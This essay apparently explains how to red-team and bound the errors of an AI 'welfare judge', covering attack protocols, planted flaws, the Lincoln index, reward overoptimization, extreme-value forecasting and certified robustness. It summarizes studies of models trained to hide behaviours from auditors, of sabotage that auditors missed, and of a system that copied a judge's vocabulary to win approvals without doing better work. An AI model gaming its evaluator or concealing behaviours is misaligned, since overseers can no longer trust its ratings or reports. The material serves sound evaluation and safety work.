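Carlini and colleagues recommend specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities in advance, because otherwise it is unclear what would count as breaking the defence. In the council's case, the attacker's goal is to find a town that the judge rates more than 10 points above the reference standard. Underrating a town doesn't count, just as the makers of a malware detector may care only about harmful programs that it classifies as harmless.

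The attackers should know everything about the judge, including its instructions and any patches, and should be able to get ratings from it. Keeping its design secret would make the test easier to pass without making the judge any better. Carlini and colleagues allow small secrets if the defender can easily replace them and attackers can't work them out. A wording chosen at random for each rating would qualify. A fixed deduction of 10 points from every rating would not, because attackers could discover it by comparing the judge's ratings with what they expected.

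Deciding what the attackers may change is harder. Researchers working on images usually allow only tiny changes, but that limit makes little sense for descriptions of towns, where one added sentence can matter a lot. The council should give attackers the same freedom as whoever will supply the real descriptions. For example, if the council's program can invent whole towns, the attackers should be able to as well, but if the judge will only receive plans from the planning office, they should be limited to plans the office could produce.

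The test could go like this:

1. The developers finish the judge and make no further changes.
2. The attackers search, then submit the towns they think it overrates, with a note explaining what is wrong with each.
3. The council mixes these with ordinary plans and gives them to a held-out panel, which sees neither the judge's ratings nor the notes.
4. If the judge's rating exceeds the panel's average by more than 10 points, a fresh panel rates the town again.
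5. The attack succeeds if the gap is still more than 10 points.

The second panel matters because attackers can submit many towns, and some will appear to exceed the tolerance by chance. Suppose they submit 200 towns that the judge overrates by only 5 points, and each panel's averages have a standard error of 4. About 21 of these towns will appear to exceed the tolerance. When the second panel rates those 21, only about two will exceed it again.

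The council can also check that the attack works. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed, so if it fails, the search must be faulty. Suppose attackers start from a description of a famine and may rewrite it however they like. If they can't get the rating above 50, their search is faulty, because they could have described a prosperous town.

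### When an attack fools the panel too

An attack can succeed without the council noticing. The test compares the judge's rating with the panel's, so it can go wrong whenever the panel does:

| Town | Judge | Panel | Recorded as | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered town, described plainly | 97 | 15 | Success | The judge overrated it |
| Altered town, with no mention of porridge | 97 | 95 | Failure | The description fooled both |
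| 300-year town, described so as to arouse dread | 85 | 30 | Success | The description fooled only the panel |

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI in 2023, raises the same problem for AI-assisted oversight. An AI assistant can protect a person from being tricked, but not in cases that fool them both.

The scoring rule makes this worse. Attackers who want recorded successes will look for towns that fool the judge but not the panel, and drop any that fool both. The council's program won't avoid towns that fool both, because it searches only for high ratings. So the towns attackers submit may not include the ones the council is most likely to approve by mistake.

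The notes can help with this. After the panel has given a town 95, the council could show the attackers' note to another panel, along with a reply from someone who defends the town. If the note mentions the porridge and the new panel rates the town only 15, the council should count the attack as a success against both the judge and the original panel. It should reward attackers at least as much for these cases as for ordinary successes. The reply is needed because skilled attackers could also persuade people that a good town is bad. If the panel understands the town and simply disagrees about contentment and friendship, no note will settle whether the attack succeeded.

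### Why a patched judge needs new attackers

Once the attackers have found the altered town, the developers will probably train the judge to rate it low. If the same attackers submit the same town again, the judge will pass, but so would a judge that had memorized the description. The developers have now used these attackers' findings to build the judge, so the attackers are no longer fully held out.

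FAR.AI's work on Go shows the value of searching for new attacks. Its researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attacker needed as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time to start winning decisively. Against a version of KataGo that had been hardened against attack, a new program trained from scratch needed 6%, about twenty times as much. The hardening made attacks take more training but didn't remove the weakness. A test that only repeated the old attack could easily have missed the remaining weakness.

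The new attackers should know what the old ones found and how the developers responded. If a patch lowers the rating of any town where engineers alter adults, the new attackers will presumably try a town whose schools raise children to want very little. If they find no failure, that is better evidence of robustness than the judge passing another test on the original town.

### Measuring the attackers

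A judge may survive an attack because it is robust or because the attackers weren't very good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that failing to find risks doesn't show that they are low. It adds that results can depend heavily on who the testers are, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run, and whether the model can use tools.

The council can test its attackers by planting known flaws in copies of the judge and seeing which ones the attackers find. For example, one copy could add 40 points to any town where residents have no privacy, while other copies have different flaws or none. Samuel Marks and colleagues used a similar design in 2025, giving teams different levels of access to a language model with a hidden objective.

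A failed attack is stronger evidence that the judge is sound when the detection rate is higher. Suppose the council thinks there is a 50% chance its judge has a certain kind of flaw. If attackers would find such a flaw 96% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers this chance to about 4%. If they would find it only 35.5% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 39%.

Both detection rates come from real experiments. For the higher one, Liu and Yang (2026, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an implausible jump in risk at a certain age, blood pressure or time since the stroke began. GPT-6 Astra could only request predictions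 and wasn't told that anyone had planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

However, it also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 that the researchers could check failed their test. Most of the ones that failed were real but small jumps. A welfare judge's attackers could flood a panel with such reports, so the council should measure false alarms as well as detections. Planting flaws also takes care. Before the first run, Liu and Yang found and fixed a problem where error messages could reveal the code that added the flaw.

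The lower rate comes from *AuditBench* by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), who gave 56 language models hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. A small AI investigator questioned each model and made up to ten guesses about its behavior. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool. Models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it were easier to catch than those that had learned it from examples, so the detection rate depends partly on how the researchers planted the behavior.

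People can fail to find planted flaws too. In Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, the human auditors missed 16 of the 33 entirely.

The detection rate for planted flaws indicates how well attackers would find the real judge's natural flaws only if both are about equally hard to find. Natural flaws may well be harder to find, because whoever plants a flaw has to think of it first. In Liu and Yang's study, a simple program written with knowledge of the three kinds of flaw found all 24. The council should therefore ask several people who don't know the attackers' methods to plant flaws of varied difficulty, and report a detection rate for each kind.

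### Estimating what every team missed

Planting flaws tests how well the attackers find known faults. The council can also estimate how many unknown faults remain by having two teams attack the same judge separately. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes this method for software, where one team looks for security flaws and a second team searches again before anyone fixes them. The overlap between the two teams' findings gives an estimate called the Lincoln index.

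Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about half of all flaws. If its 15 flaws are half of the total, the total is 30:

estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30.

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, which leaves about 5 that neither found.

This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Both assumptions are doubtful, and when they are wrong, the estimate will usually be too low. Suppose the judge has 100 flaws. Each team has a 70% chance of finding each of 20 easy ones, but only a 5% chance of finding each of 80 hard ones. On average, each team will find 18 flaws, about 10 of which the other team will also find. The estimated total is 18 × 18 / 10, or about 32, which implies that about 6 remain beyond the 26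 the teams found. The actual number remaining is about 74, and nearly all of them are hard to find.

Software flaws do seem to differ in this way. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the browsers Chromium and Firefox, found that people rediscover some types of vulnerability significantly more often than others. More severe vulnerabilities were rediscovered more often, which is mildly reassuring, though they also earned higher rewards. A welfare judge may not follow this pattern, since its worst errors could be about the strangest towns.

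Teams that use the same methods will miss the same flaws. In Liu and Yang's study, the three runs on each model always agreed, so every run found the same 23 of the 24 flaws. Treating two of those runs as separate teams gives an estimated total of 23 × 23 / 23 = 23, which wrongly implies that no flaws remain. Two teams that rely on the same AI system could easily make this mistake on a larger scale.

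The estimate can also be too high if the teams are good at finding different things. In *AuditBench*, the investigator using ordinary chat identified a hidden behavior about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it also had transcripts from an automated testing program, it identified the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. Two teams with such different strengths would have little overlap even if together they had found nearly every flaw. But shared blind spots and hard-to-find flaws seem more likely for a welfare judge, so the council should treat 5 as closer to a minimum than a best guess.

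A more basic difficulty is that the estimate depends on what counts as a single flaw. A town where everyone wants porridge and one where everyone wants soup may be two flaws or one. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, finds no reason to think that the supply of undiscovered software vulnerabilities has a practical limit, and recommends quick fixes and resilient systems over trying to find every flaw. If welfare judges are similar, a low estimate mostly shows that these two teams have run out of ideas for attacks.

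### Moral judgment under attack

Several experiments in 2026 put pressure on models' moral judgments, but none of them combined adaptive, held-out attackers with a human reference standard.

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, reports the most encouraging result. Singh trained a model to make moral choices and tested it on 205 scenarios under five kinds of attack. Each choice received a score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) for qualities such as harm and deception. On average, the attacks raised the untrained model's score by 0.175 and the trained model's by 0.030. Training with random rewards made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come just from seeing attacks during training.

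Fictional role-play still raised the trained model's score from 0.045 to 0.167 when it used a character that Singh had left out of training. More generic role-play, which the training had included, barely worked. This is a small example of why a patched model needs testing by new attackers. The scores came from one research group's annotations, not a panel, so the experiment can't show whether the choices were good by most people's standards.

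Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, added pressures such as urgency and deception over several rounds of conversation. They found substantial differences between three models, and a decline over the conversation that didn't show up with single questions. A program scored the answers by looking for toxic language, certain patterns of unsafe advice, and refusal phrases. Refusals raised the score, so a model could do well by declining to answer. The researchers say they look at the whole distribution of scores to catch this, but a high score on this test is still weak evidence of good moral judgment.

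When van Nuenen and Sachdeva reworded their Reddit dilemmas, they compared each new verdict with the same model's usual verdict on the original story, not with a human standard. They also added short persuasive remarks. Models tended to blame narrators more when the narrators said that other people blamed them, but narrators' attempts to defend themselves often backfired. The researchers used the same edits for every model and didn't adjust them after seeing what worked. An attacker who did so could probably change more verdicts, but the study doesn't show how many more.

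### Whether anyone will search that hard

This effort may be unnecessary if nobody will search for the judge's worst errors. A council that reads a dozen plans from its own staff needs a judge that is accurate about such plans. It has little reason to reject that judge because specialists spent a month finding one bizarre town that the judge got wrong.

Making a judge more robust can also make it less accurate on ordinary cases. FAR.AI's paper gives the example of a leading image classifier from 2022 with guarantees against small changes. It labeled 84% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 91% for the best classifier without such guarantees. Singh's training lowered accuracy on a standard set of moral questions by about 11 percentage points. If a council uses its judge only for ordinary plans and nobody attacks it, insisting on protection from attacks could leave the council with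 a worse judge.

The usual reply is that a search for high ratings is already an attack, even if nobody means any harm. The council's program ends up exploiting the judge's errors without any intent to deceive. An AI that plans by considering many actions and choosing the one it rates highest could exploit errors in its own ratings in the same way.

Critics answer that a sensible agent wouldn't plan like this. People know they can be fooled, so they don't hire someone to write the most convincing plan possible and then follow it. Similarly, an AI that wants diamonds has no obvious reason to look for fakes that would pass its own test. But it may not regard them as fakes. If its concept of a diamond includes an imitation that is easier to make, making the imitation will seem like an efficient way to get diamonds. It is unclear who is right about future agents, but the council's program is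 the kind of naive search that the critics say a sensible agent would avoid.

This dispute is closely related to one about value fragility, the claim that pursuing one set of values to an extreme will usually lead to a future that is poor by the standards of a slightly different set. Language models answer ordinary moral questions well enough that some people think the claim is out of date, and suggest using a model's judgments directly as the goal for a more powerful system. Others object that a model can understand human values without having them. That is a good objection to trusting the model to act, but it matters less when the model only judges, because then its ratings are the goal. The remaining question is whether those ratings stay accurate when a powerful system searches for high ones.

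Optimists expect larger models to be harder to fool and better at recognizing unfamiliar cases. Pessimists reply that searches will also become more powerful, and will find unfamiliar cases that the judge doesn't recognize as unfamiliar. FAR.AI proposed measuring how robustness changes as models grow, to study whether the models or the searches improve faster.

Fragility also depends on how far the search goes beyond ordinary plans, since different theories of welfare mostly agree about those. If the council considers only plans that its staff could carry out next year, a judge with slightly wrong values may do almost no damage.

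Attackers are useful even if nobody will ever search hard, because random tests easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues note that if a powerful attacker can't make a system fail, the system is unlikely to fail by accident either. For a council choosing among a dozen ordinary plans, this is a useful extra check but hardly a requirement. Worst-case robustness seems like the right standard if the council selects from a million descriptions or trains a program on the judge's ratings.

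### Designs that tolerate a fooled judge

If no judge can meet that demand, the council can try to limit the harm when someone fools the judge. FAR.AI calls this fault tolerance and compares it to restricting what a computer program may do so that a security flaw causes less damage.

The program could write its plans without seeing any of the judge's ratings, and the judge could check the finished plans once. This removes most of the pressure to exploit the judge, but only if the council doesn't send rejected plans back for revision. Each revision gives the program another chance to find an error in the judge's ratings.

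The council could also require approval from several checks, such as a judge from another developer and an inspector who visits households. Such checks help most when they fail for different reasons. The program that beat KataGo won only about 3% of its games against two other Go programs it hadn't trained against. But a person on the FAR.AI team adapted the program's strategy after a few games and then often beat one of them. An attacker who can practice against every check may eventually get past them all.

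After fixing an error in the judge, the council should discard the towns its program developed under the old ratings and restart the search from ordinary plans. Otherwise, the program may keep some of what it learned from exploiting the error. FAR.AI suggests a similar reset for AI systems in training, and notes that comparing the old and new results can help detect exploitation. If the new search leads to very different towns, the old judge may have been misdirecting the search.

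Finally, the council could let the judge choose only among plans that residents can reverse. If the judge overrates the four-day week, the town may have a disappointing year and then go back to five days. The altered town would not qualify, because once the engineers had finished, nobody would want to go back.

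## How much searching the judgment can withstand

Attackers who find nothing wrong with a judge in an afternoon might still find the altered town in a month. Anyone who claims that the judge is robust should therefore state how much searching the claim covers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much the amount of searching can matter. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small language models trained to refuse them. Counting only the most likely reply to each request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 random replies to each request, Llama answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 63.9%.

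A search can also exploit a welfare judge whose ratings vary when the same question is repeated. Suppose its ratings of one plan have a standard deviation of 3 points. A program that asks 1,000 times and keeps the highest rating will get a score about 10 points above the average without changing the plan. The search budget should therefore count repeated questions as well as new plans.

### What to count

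Queries are easy to count and limit, but a skilled attacker's query is more likely to expose a flaw than one a program writes at random. Measuring computation takes into account the work of writing each query. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied the trade-off between the number of queries and the computation used to write each one. With a fixed amount of computation, an attacker could generate, say, 50,000 queries with a small model or 5,000 with a larger one that uses ten times as much computation per query. In one example, the smaller model was the better choice because it could write so many more queries, even though the larger model did better for a given number of queries. The council should therefore report both the number of queries and who or what wrote them.

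Expert hours are the natural unit for ingenuity, which queries and computation don't measure. But experts differ a lot, and an hour with this year's AI assistant may accomplish as much as a week with last year's. Planted flaws can roughly calibrate the hours. If a team usually needs 20 hours to find a planted flaw, 10 hours without a finding are very weak evidence of robustness, and 200 hours are much stronger evidence.

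These units have no fixed conversion rate, so the council should probably report several. Someone else can check a claim such as "We found no overrating above 10 points in a million drafts from this program, or in 200 hours of work by these four attackers."

### Best-of-n and KL divergence

The simplest search is best-of-n, where a program writes n independent drafts and keeps the one that the judge rates highest. KL divergence measures how far this selection shifts the result from an ordinary draft. Each possible draft has a ratio, which is the probability that the search returns it divided by the probability that a single attempt produces it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, weighted by how often the search returns each draft. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

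Suppose that no two drafts tie, and let u be a draft's rank, from 0 for the lowest rating to 1 for the highest. A random draft is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n has the probability density nu^(n−1), because the other n − 1 drafts must all rank below it. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, this is 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats. For n = 1,000,000, it is 13.8 − 1.0 = 12.8 nats. Searching a thousand times as many drafts therefore adds only 6.9 nats.

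*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound, so the true figure can be lower, for example when drafts tie. If the judge gives its top rating to a tenth of all drafts and the program picks at random among those, the figure is at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, even with a million drafts.

The council's program rewrites the drafts that the judge scores highly instead of writing a million independent ones, so it can go much further with the same number of queries. Suppose it runs ten rounds, and in each round it writes 1,000 versions of the last winner and keeps the best, for a total of 10,000 queries. Each round adds at most 5.9 nats, so the result can be as far as 59 nats from what ten rounds of random rewriting would give. A single round of best-of-n would need about 10^26 drafts to go that far.

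### Errors close to ordinary cases

A search that stays close to ordinary drafts is not always safer than one that goes further. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a counterexample. In the council's terms, a program writes three descriptions equally often. All three are worth 0, but the judge rates one of them 100, so on average it overrates the program's drafts by 33 points.

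One search changes the three frequencies to 70%, 15% and 15%, with the faulty description at 15%. This moves the distribution 0.280 nats and lowers the average overrating to 15 points. Another search raises the faulty description to 40% and lowers one of the others by the same amount. This moves the distribution only 0.013 nats, about a twentieth as far, but raises the average overrating to 40 points. The second search is more dangerous because it makes the faulty description more common.

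Wahi also cites a real system that revised its own instructions to get more approvals from an AI judge. After one revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the judge passed 80.0% of the system's explanations, up from 23.1%. The system's job was to find defects, and its precision at that didn't change.

Limits on the number of edits are even less reliable than limits on KL divergence, because adding one sentence about engineers can turn a pleasant town into the altered town. The council can still use distance to limit an attack, but it shouldn't assume that the nearest scenarios are safe and spend all its testing on the strangest ones.

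### Higher ratings, worse towns

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a search gets more intensive. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a large reward model, which scores replies to predict what people prefer. They trained smaller models to predict which replies the large model would score higher, and used these as judges. Then they selected replies that a small judge scored highly and checked how the large model scored them.

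The small judge's score kept rising as the search went on. The large model's score rose at first, peaked, and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in true quality followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Roughly, α describes how much real quality the early selection brings, and β how quickly the judge's errors take over. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Suppose that α is 10 points and β is 3 for the council's judge:

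| Drafts | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 43 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | −2.6 |

The residents do best if the council stops at 43 drafts. If it looks at a million, they end up slightly worse off than if it had taken the first draft it saw.

Gao and colleagues chose their formula after searches of up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger judges had a smaller β, so their errors reduced the gains from search more slowly. Training by reinforcement learning, which gradually adjusts the model that writes the replies, followed a different curve, d(α − β ln d), and used far more KL divergence for the same rise and fall. So 12.8 nats of reinforcement learning and 12.8 nats of best-of-n are different amounts of search. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment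 Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate judge.

These are old, small models, and the council would have to measure α and β for its own judge. The decline also isn't inevitable, since a judge that overrates every town equally still picks the best one. In an example with five possible outputs, Wahi shows that the pattern depends on where the errors are. When the errors are on rare outputs, best-of-n first raises true quality from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowers it toward 0.10 as n grows. When the biggest error is on the most common output, true quality falls from the start.

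In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when maximizing a proxy leaves people worse off than when they started. In one example, the value of a world is its happiness plus its beauty, and limited resources mean that 2^happiness + 2^beauty can't exceed 20. Someone who maximizes happiness alone ends up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so the world's total value is 4.25. That is a loss if the world began with 3 units of each, for a total of 6, but a slight gain if it began with 2 units of each, for a total of 4.

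The outcome therefore depends on how much people already have of the goods the proxy ignores. Neth shows that a proxy eventually does harm if some good it ignores is now above its minimum and losing that good entirely would make any feasible world worse than the present one. Both conditions seem to hold for friendship in most towns. The result concerns the long run, so the council can't use it to predict when the decline will begin.

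Neth's most practical remedy is to stop searching when the results start getting worse. The council could ask fresh residents to rate the winning draft after 10 drafts, then 100, then 1,000, and stop when the ratings fall. The residents need only tell whether the winners are getting better or worse, but they may be unable to do even that if the later winning drafts mislead them too.

### What 300,000 comparisons can support

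A judge that has learned more about people's preferences should withstand more searching. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) calculate that if a judge has learned from M human comparisons and the search budget is K nats, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K.

The square root comes from the normal distribution. Suppose that the true values of drafts are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ. The best of m drafts is then about σ√(2 ln m) better than average, and it takes roughly ln m nats of selection to pick it out. A budget of K nats therefore can't gain more than σ√(2K). The data set another limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different drafts, and if values are independent, they teach the judge nothing about any other draft. Combining the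 two limits gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of drafts that are relevant to the question at hand. Aouad and colleagues also show that a judge with well-chosen comparisons can reach about σ√(2 min{K, ln(p√(2M))}) when the budgets are large. This is lower because their method compares every pair within a group of only √(2M) drafts.

Suppose that the council has 300,000 comparisons, all drafts are relevant (p = 1), and σ is 5 points:

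| Drafts searched | K | Gain with well-chosen comparisons | Upper limit for any judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 | about 17 points | 17 points |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | about 18 points | 25 points |
| No limit | No limit | about 18 points | 26 points |

Going from a thousand drafts to a million might therefore add eight points or only one. Doubling the number of comparisons to 600,000 raises the upper limit by less than a point, and doubling the limit would take about 6 × 10^22 comparisons.

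The limit also lets the council detect inflated ratings. If an average draft is worth 50, no judge that has learned only from these comparisons can find winners worth more than 76 on average. If it typically rates its winners 97, it is overrating them by at least 21 points. A language model has also learned from other text, so this check applies only if the comparisons are its only source of information about what people value.

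To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. A small model wrote 600 replies to each prompt, and the researchers paired these off into 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people and chose the better reply in each pair. The researchers trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each judge, they then measured how high true quality rose on 128 new prompts in searches of up to 8,192 replies.

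For the smallest type of judge, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. But a curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better when the researchers added noise to the preferences. The √(ln M) curve fitted significantly better for the larger judges. This is good evidence that the returns to extra comparisons diminish quickly and somewhat weaker evidence for the exact formula, though the experiment didn't collect any preferences from people.

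An actual judge can fall far short of these limits. In Landesberg's March 2026 study, GPT-5 picked the best of four chatbot responses only 31.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Best-of-4 is a search of just 0.6 nats. Even when GPT-5 compared tied responses directly, it chose correctly in only 66.3% of pairs with small differences in quality, versus 94.1% of pairs with large ones. This weakness matters more in larger searches, because the best few drafts out of a million will tend to be close in quality.

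### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask more generally how much information about people's values an AI's objective must contain to avoid a catastrophe. They consider a fixed objective that scores outcomes, given to a very capable AI that knows the world well enough to maximize it.

One definition of a catastrophe is a result below some threshold between two baselines. The better baseline is what an AI could achieve if it acted with no knowledge of the world or of people's values. An untrained robot, for example, falls over, which is useless but mostly harmless. The worse baseline is what a capable AI would achieve by pursuing a goal that someone chose without knowing what people value. Such an AI might rearrange the whole world for no good reason. Under these assumptions, a bad objective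 is dangerous because the AI pursuing it is competent.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound:

information ≥ (1/a) × D(V, v).

Here V is the threshold for catastrophe, and v is the worse baseline plus half the standard deviation of its results. D(V, v) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The remaining term, a, is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable AI could bring it about, averaged over the ways the world might be.

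The factor 1/a is there because an objective that identifies one good town is no use if nobody can build that town. It needs to identify enough good towns that at least one is likely to be possible, which takes about 1/a towns.

If V is 0.5 and v is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If each outcome also has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the objective must contain at least 4 million bits about people's values. A comparison supplies at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons could not be enough. With a one-in-a-billion chance, the minimum is 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which a phone could easily store but which is far more than a panel could supply.

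Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be much larger. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion depends heavily on which figures are realistic, and the theorem doesn't show which are.

It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one town is a good place to live gives no information about an otherwise identical town with one more street lamp. Real judges don't have to learn about welfare this way.

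A second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups that each have a single value, though different groups are still independent. The bound keeps its form, except that a becomes the chance that the AI can reach at least part of a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. If a group's members are either all attainable or all out of reach, a doesn't change.

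How much grouping helps depends on whether that is true. Suppose a group contains 1,000 similar towns, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is then about one in 1,000, and the minimum falls from 4 million bits to 4,000, which the council's 300,000 comparisons could conceivably supply.

Marklund and colleagues also present a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They add a penalty that keeps the AI's behavior close to the harmless baseline. Some objective and some strength of penalty will then do better than the baseline, however little information people can supply, as long as some of the equally good uninformed policies turn out better than others. This fits the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, where the first few dozen drafts can help even if a million would do harm. But the theorem doesn't show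 how to find the right objective or penalty, and the improvement could be tiny.

### Whether a general grasp of welfare escapes the theorem

If a language model has learned that loneliness is usually bad for people, it can apply this to millions of towns that nobody has described. The second theorem allows no generalization between groups, so it doesn't cover such a model.

The theorems also assume that, given people's true values, the objective contains no information about which outcomes are attainable. A language model may violate this assumption because it learns about values and about the world from the same text. It may have learned a lot about the kinds of town that people could build, and its judgments need to be accurate only for those towns.

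Both points suggest that a model with a general grasp of welfare needs much less information than the theorems imply. But its ratings may still be unsafe to maximize. The theorems give only a minimum, and a model can have plenty of information about people's values and still be wrong about the altered town. In ordinary towns, people who get what they want usually have friends as well, so a model can't learn from those towns which of the two matters when engineers separate them.

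Independence between groups therefore describes most towns poorly, but it may be fairly accurate for the strangest towns, since ordinary ones may reveal little about them. The theorems probably don't apply to a judge with a general grasp of welfare, and the council then has to test how far that grasp extends.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Since the council can't test every town, it might try to predict the worst failures from milder ones, much as hydrologists estimate the height of a thousand-year flood from a century of records. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics behind such estimates, describes how the largest values in a sample tend to grow as the sample gets bigger.

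Jones and colleagues applied it to language models. For each query, they measured the probability that a model would respond in some harmful way, even if it had not yet done so. They converted these probabilities to scores. According to the theory, the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity, so they fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

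The council could do the same with overrating. Suppose that the judge overrates one random draft in 100 by at least 4 points, and one in 1,000 by at least 6. If this trend continues in a straight line, each tenfold increase in rarity adds 2 points. The council would then expect about one draft in 100,000 to be overrated by at least 10 points, which is the tolerance, and the worst in a million to be overrated by about 12.

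Noise in the residents' ratings could easily distort this forecast. If each average has a standard error of 4 points, the largest apparent overrating among 1,000 drafts will be about 13 points even if the judge is perfect. A fresh panel would have to confirm the worst cases before the council drew the line, as in the attack test.

More seriously, a random sample can easily miss a rare kind of failure. If no town with altered desires appears among the 1,000 drafts, the forecast stays at 12 points, even though the score of the worst draft in a million could be 82 points too high.

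In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify the method's two assumptions: that the line stays straight far beyond the data, and that the sample includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. They tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic in a dataset, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

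One proposal is to train the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to predict. In two artificial tests, this reduced the squared forecasting error by factors of 14 and about 60. This is promising when developers can easily measure a judge's errors, but the council would need residents' ratings to measure overrating during training. A new kind of search could also reach failures that the training never included.

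The method also relies on only the small part of a sample that is relevant to the extremes, as *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of the field, explains. The review also notes that AI weather models trained on past data perform worse than physics-based models on record-breaking weather. A judge that has learned from ordinary towns may have a similar problem, and welfare has no equivalent of physics on which to base an alternative model.

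Another approach is to make rare failures more common and then correct the estimate to account for this. Angell and colleagues altered language models to make harmful replies more likely, then weighted each reply by how much less likely it was in the original model. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from only 500 replies. The council could have its program write about altered desires 1,000 times as often as usual and count each resulting failure as a thousandth of a failure. That would give a good estimate for altered desires, but somebody would first have to think of testing them. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

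### Mathematical guarantees

A proof would be better than a forecast, because it could cover scenarios that nobody has tried. Wahi gives a simple guarantee of this kind. Suppose that the judge's errors all lie within a range of width w. A search that moves a given KL divergence from ordinary drafts can then increase the average overrating by at most

w√(KL/2).

This is true for any method of search, but the guarantee is weak. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judge could be wrong by anywhere from −100 to 100, so w is 200. Best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.19, and the formula allows it to add up to 62 points of overrating. To guarantee no more than 10 extra points, the council would have to keep the KL divergence below 0.005, which rules out even choosing between two drafts. The guarantee also covers only the average result, so the search could still select a terrible town.

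If the council knew that the judge was never wrong by more than 5 points in either direction, w would be 10 and the guarantee would be much tighter, but the council would then already know that the judge was robust.

An older kind of guarantee covers individual cases. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved a tight guarantee for randomized smoothing, a method that protects image classifiers against deliberately altered pictures. The method adds random noise to a picture many times and takes the classifier's most common answer. If that answer leads the others by a wide enough margin, no alteration below a certain size can change it.

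The same idea works for text. Suppose a description has 100 sentences. The judge rates many random selections of ten sentences, and the council uses the average. Any one sentence appears in only a tenth of the selections, so rewriting it can't change the average by more than 10 points.

This may be the wrong guarantee for a welfare judge. If the rewritten sentence reveals that engineers have altered what the residents want, the correct rating might fall by 80 points. The smoothed judge can't lower its rating by more than 10, so it would get the town badly wrong. The council could safely use such a certificate only for changes it knows don't affect welfare, such as different spellings of the street names.

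### A stronger optimizer

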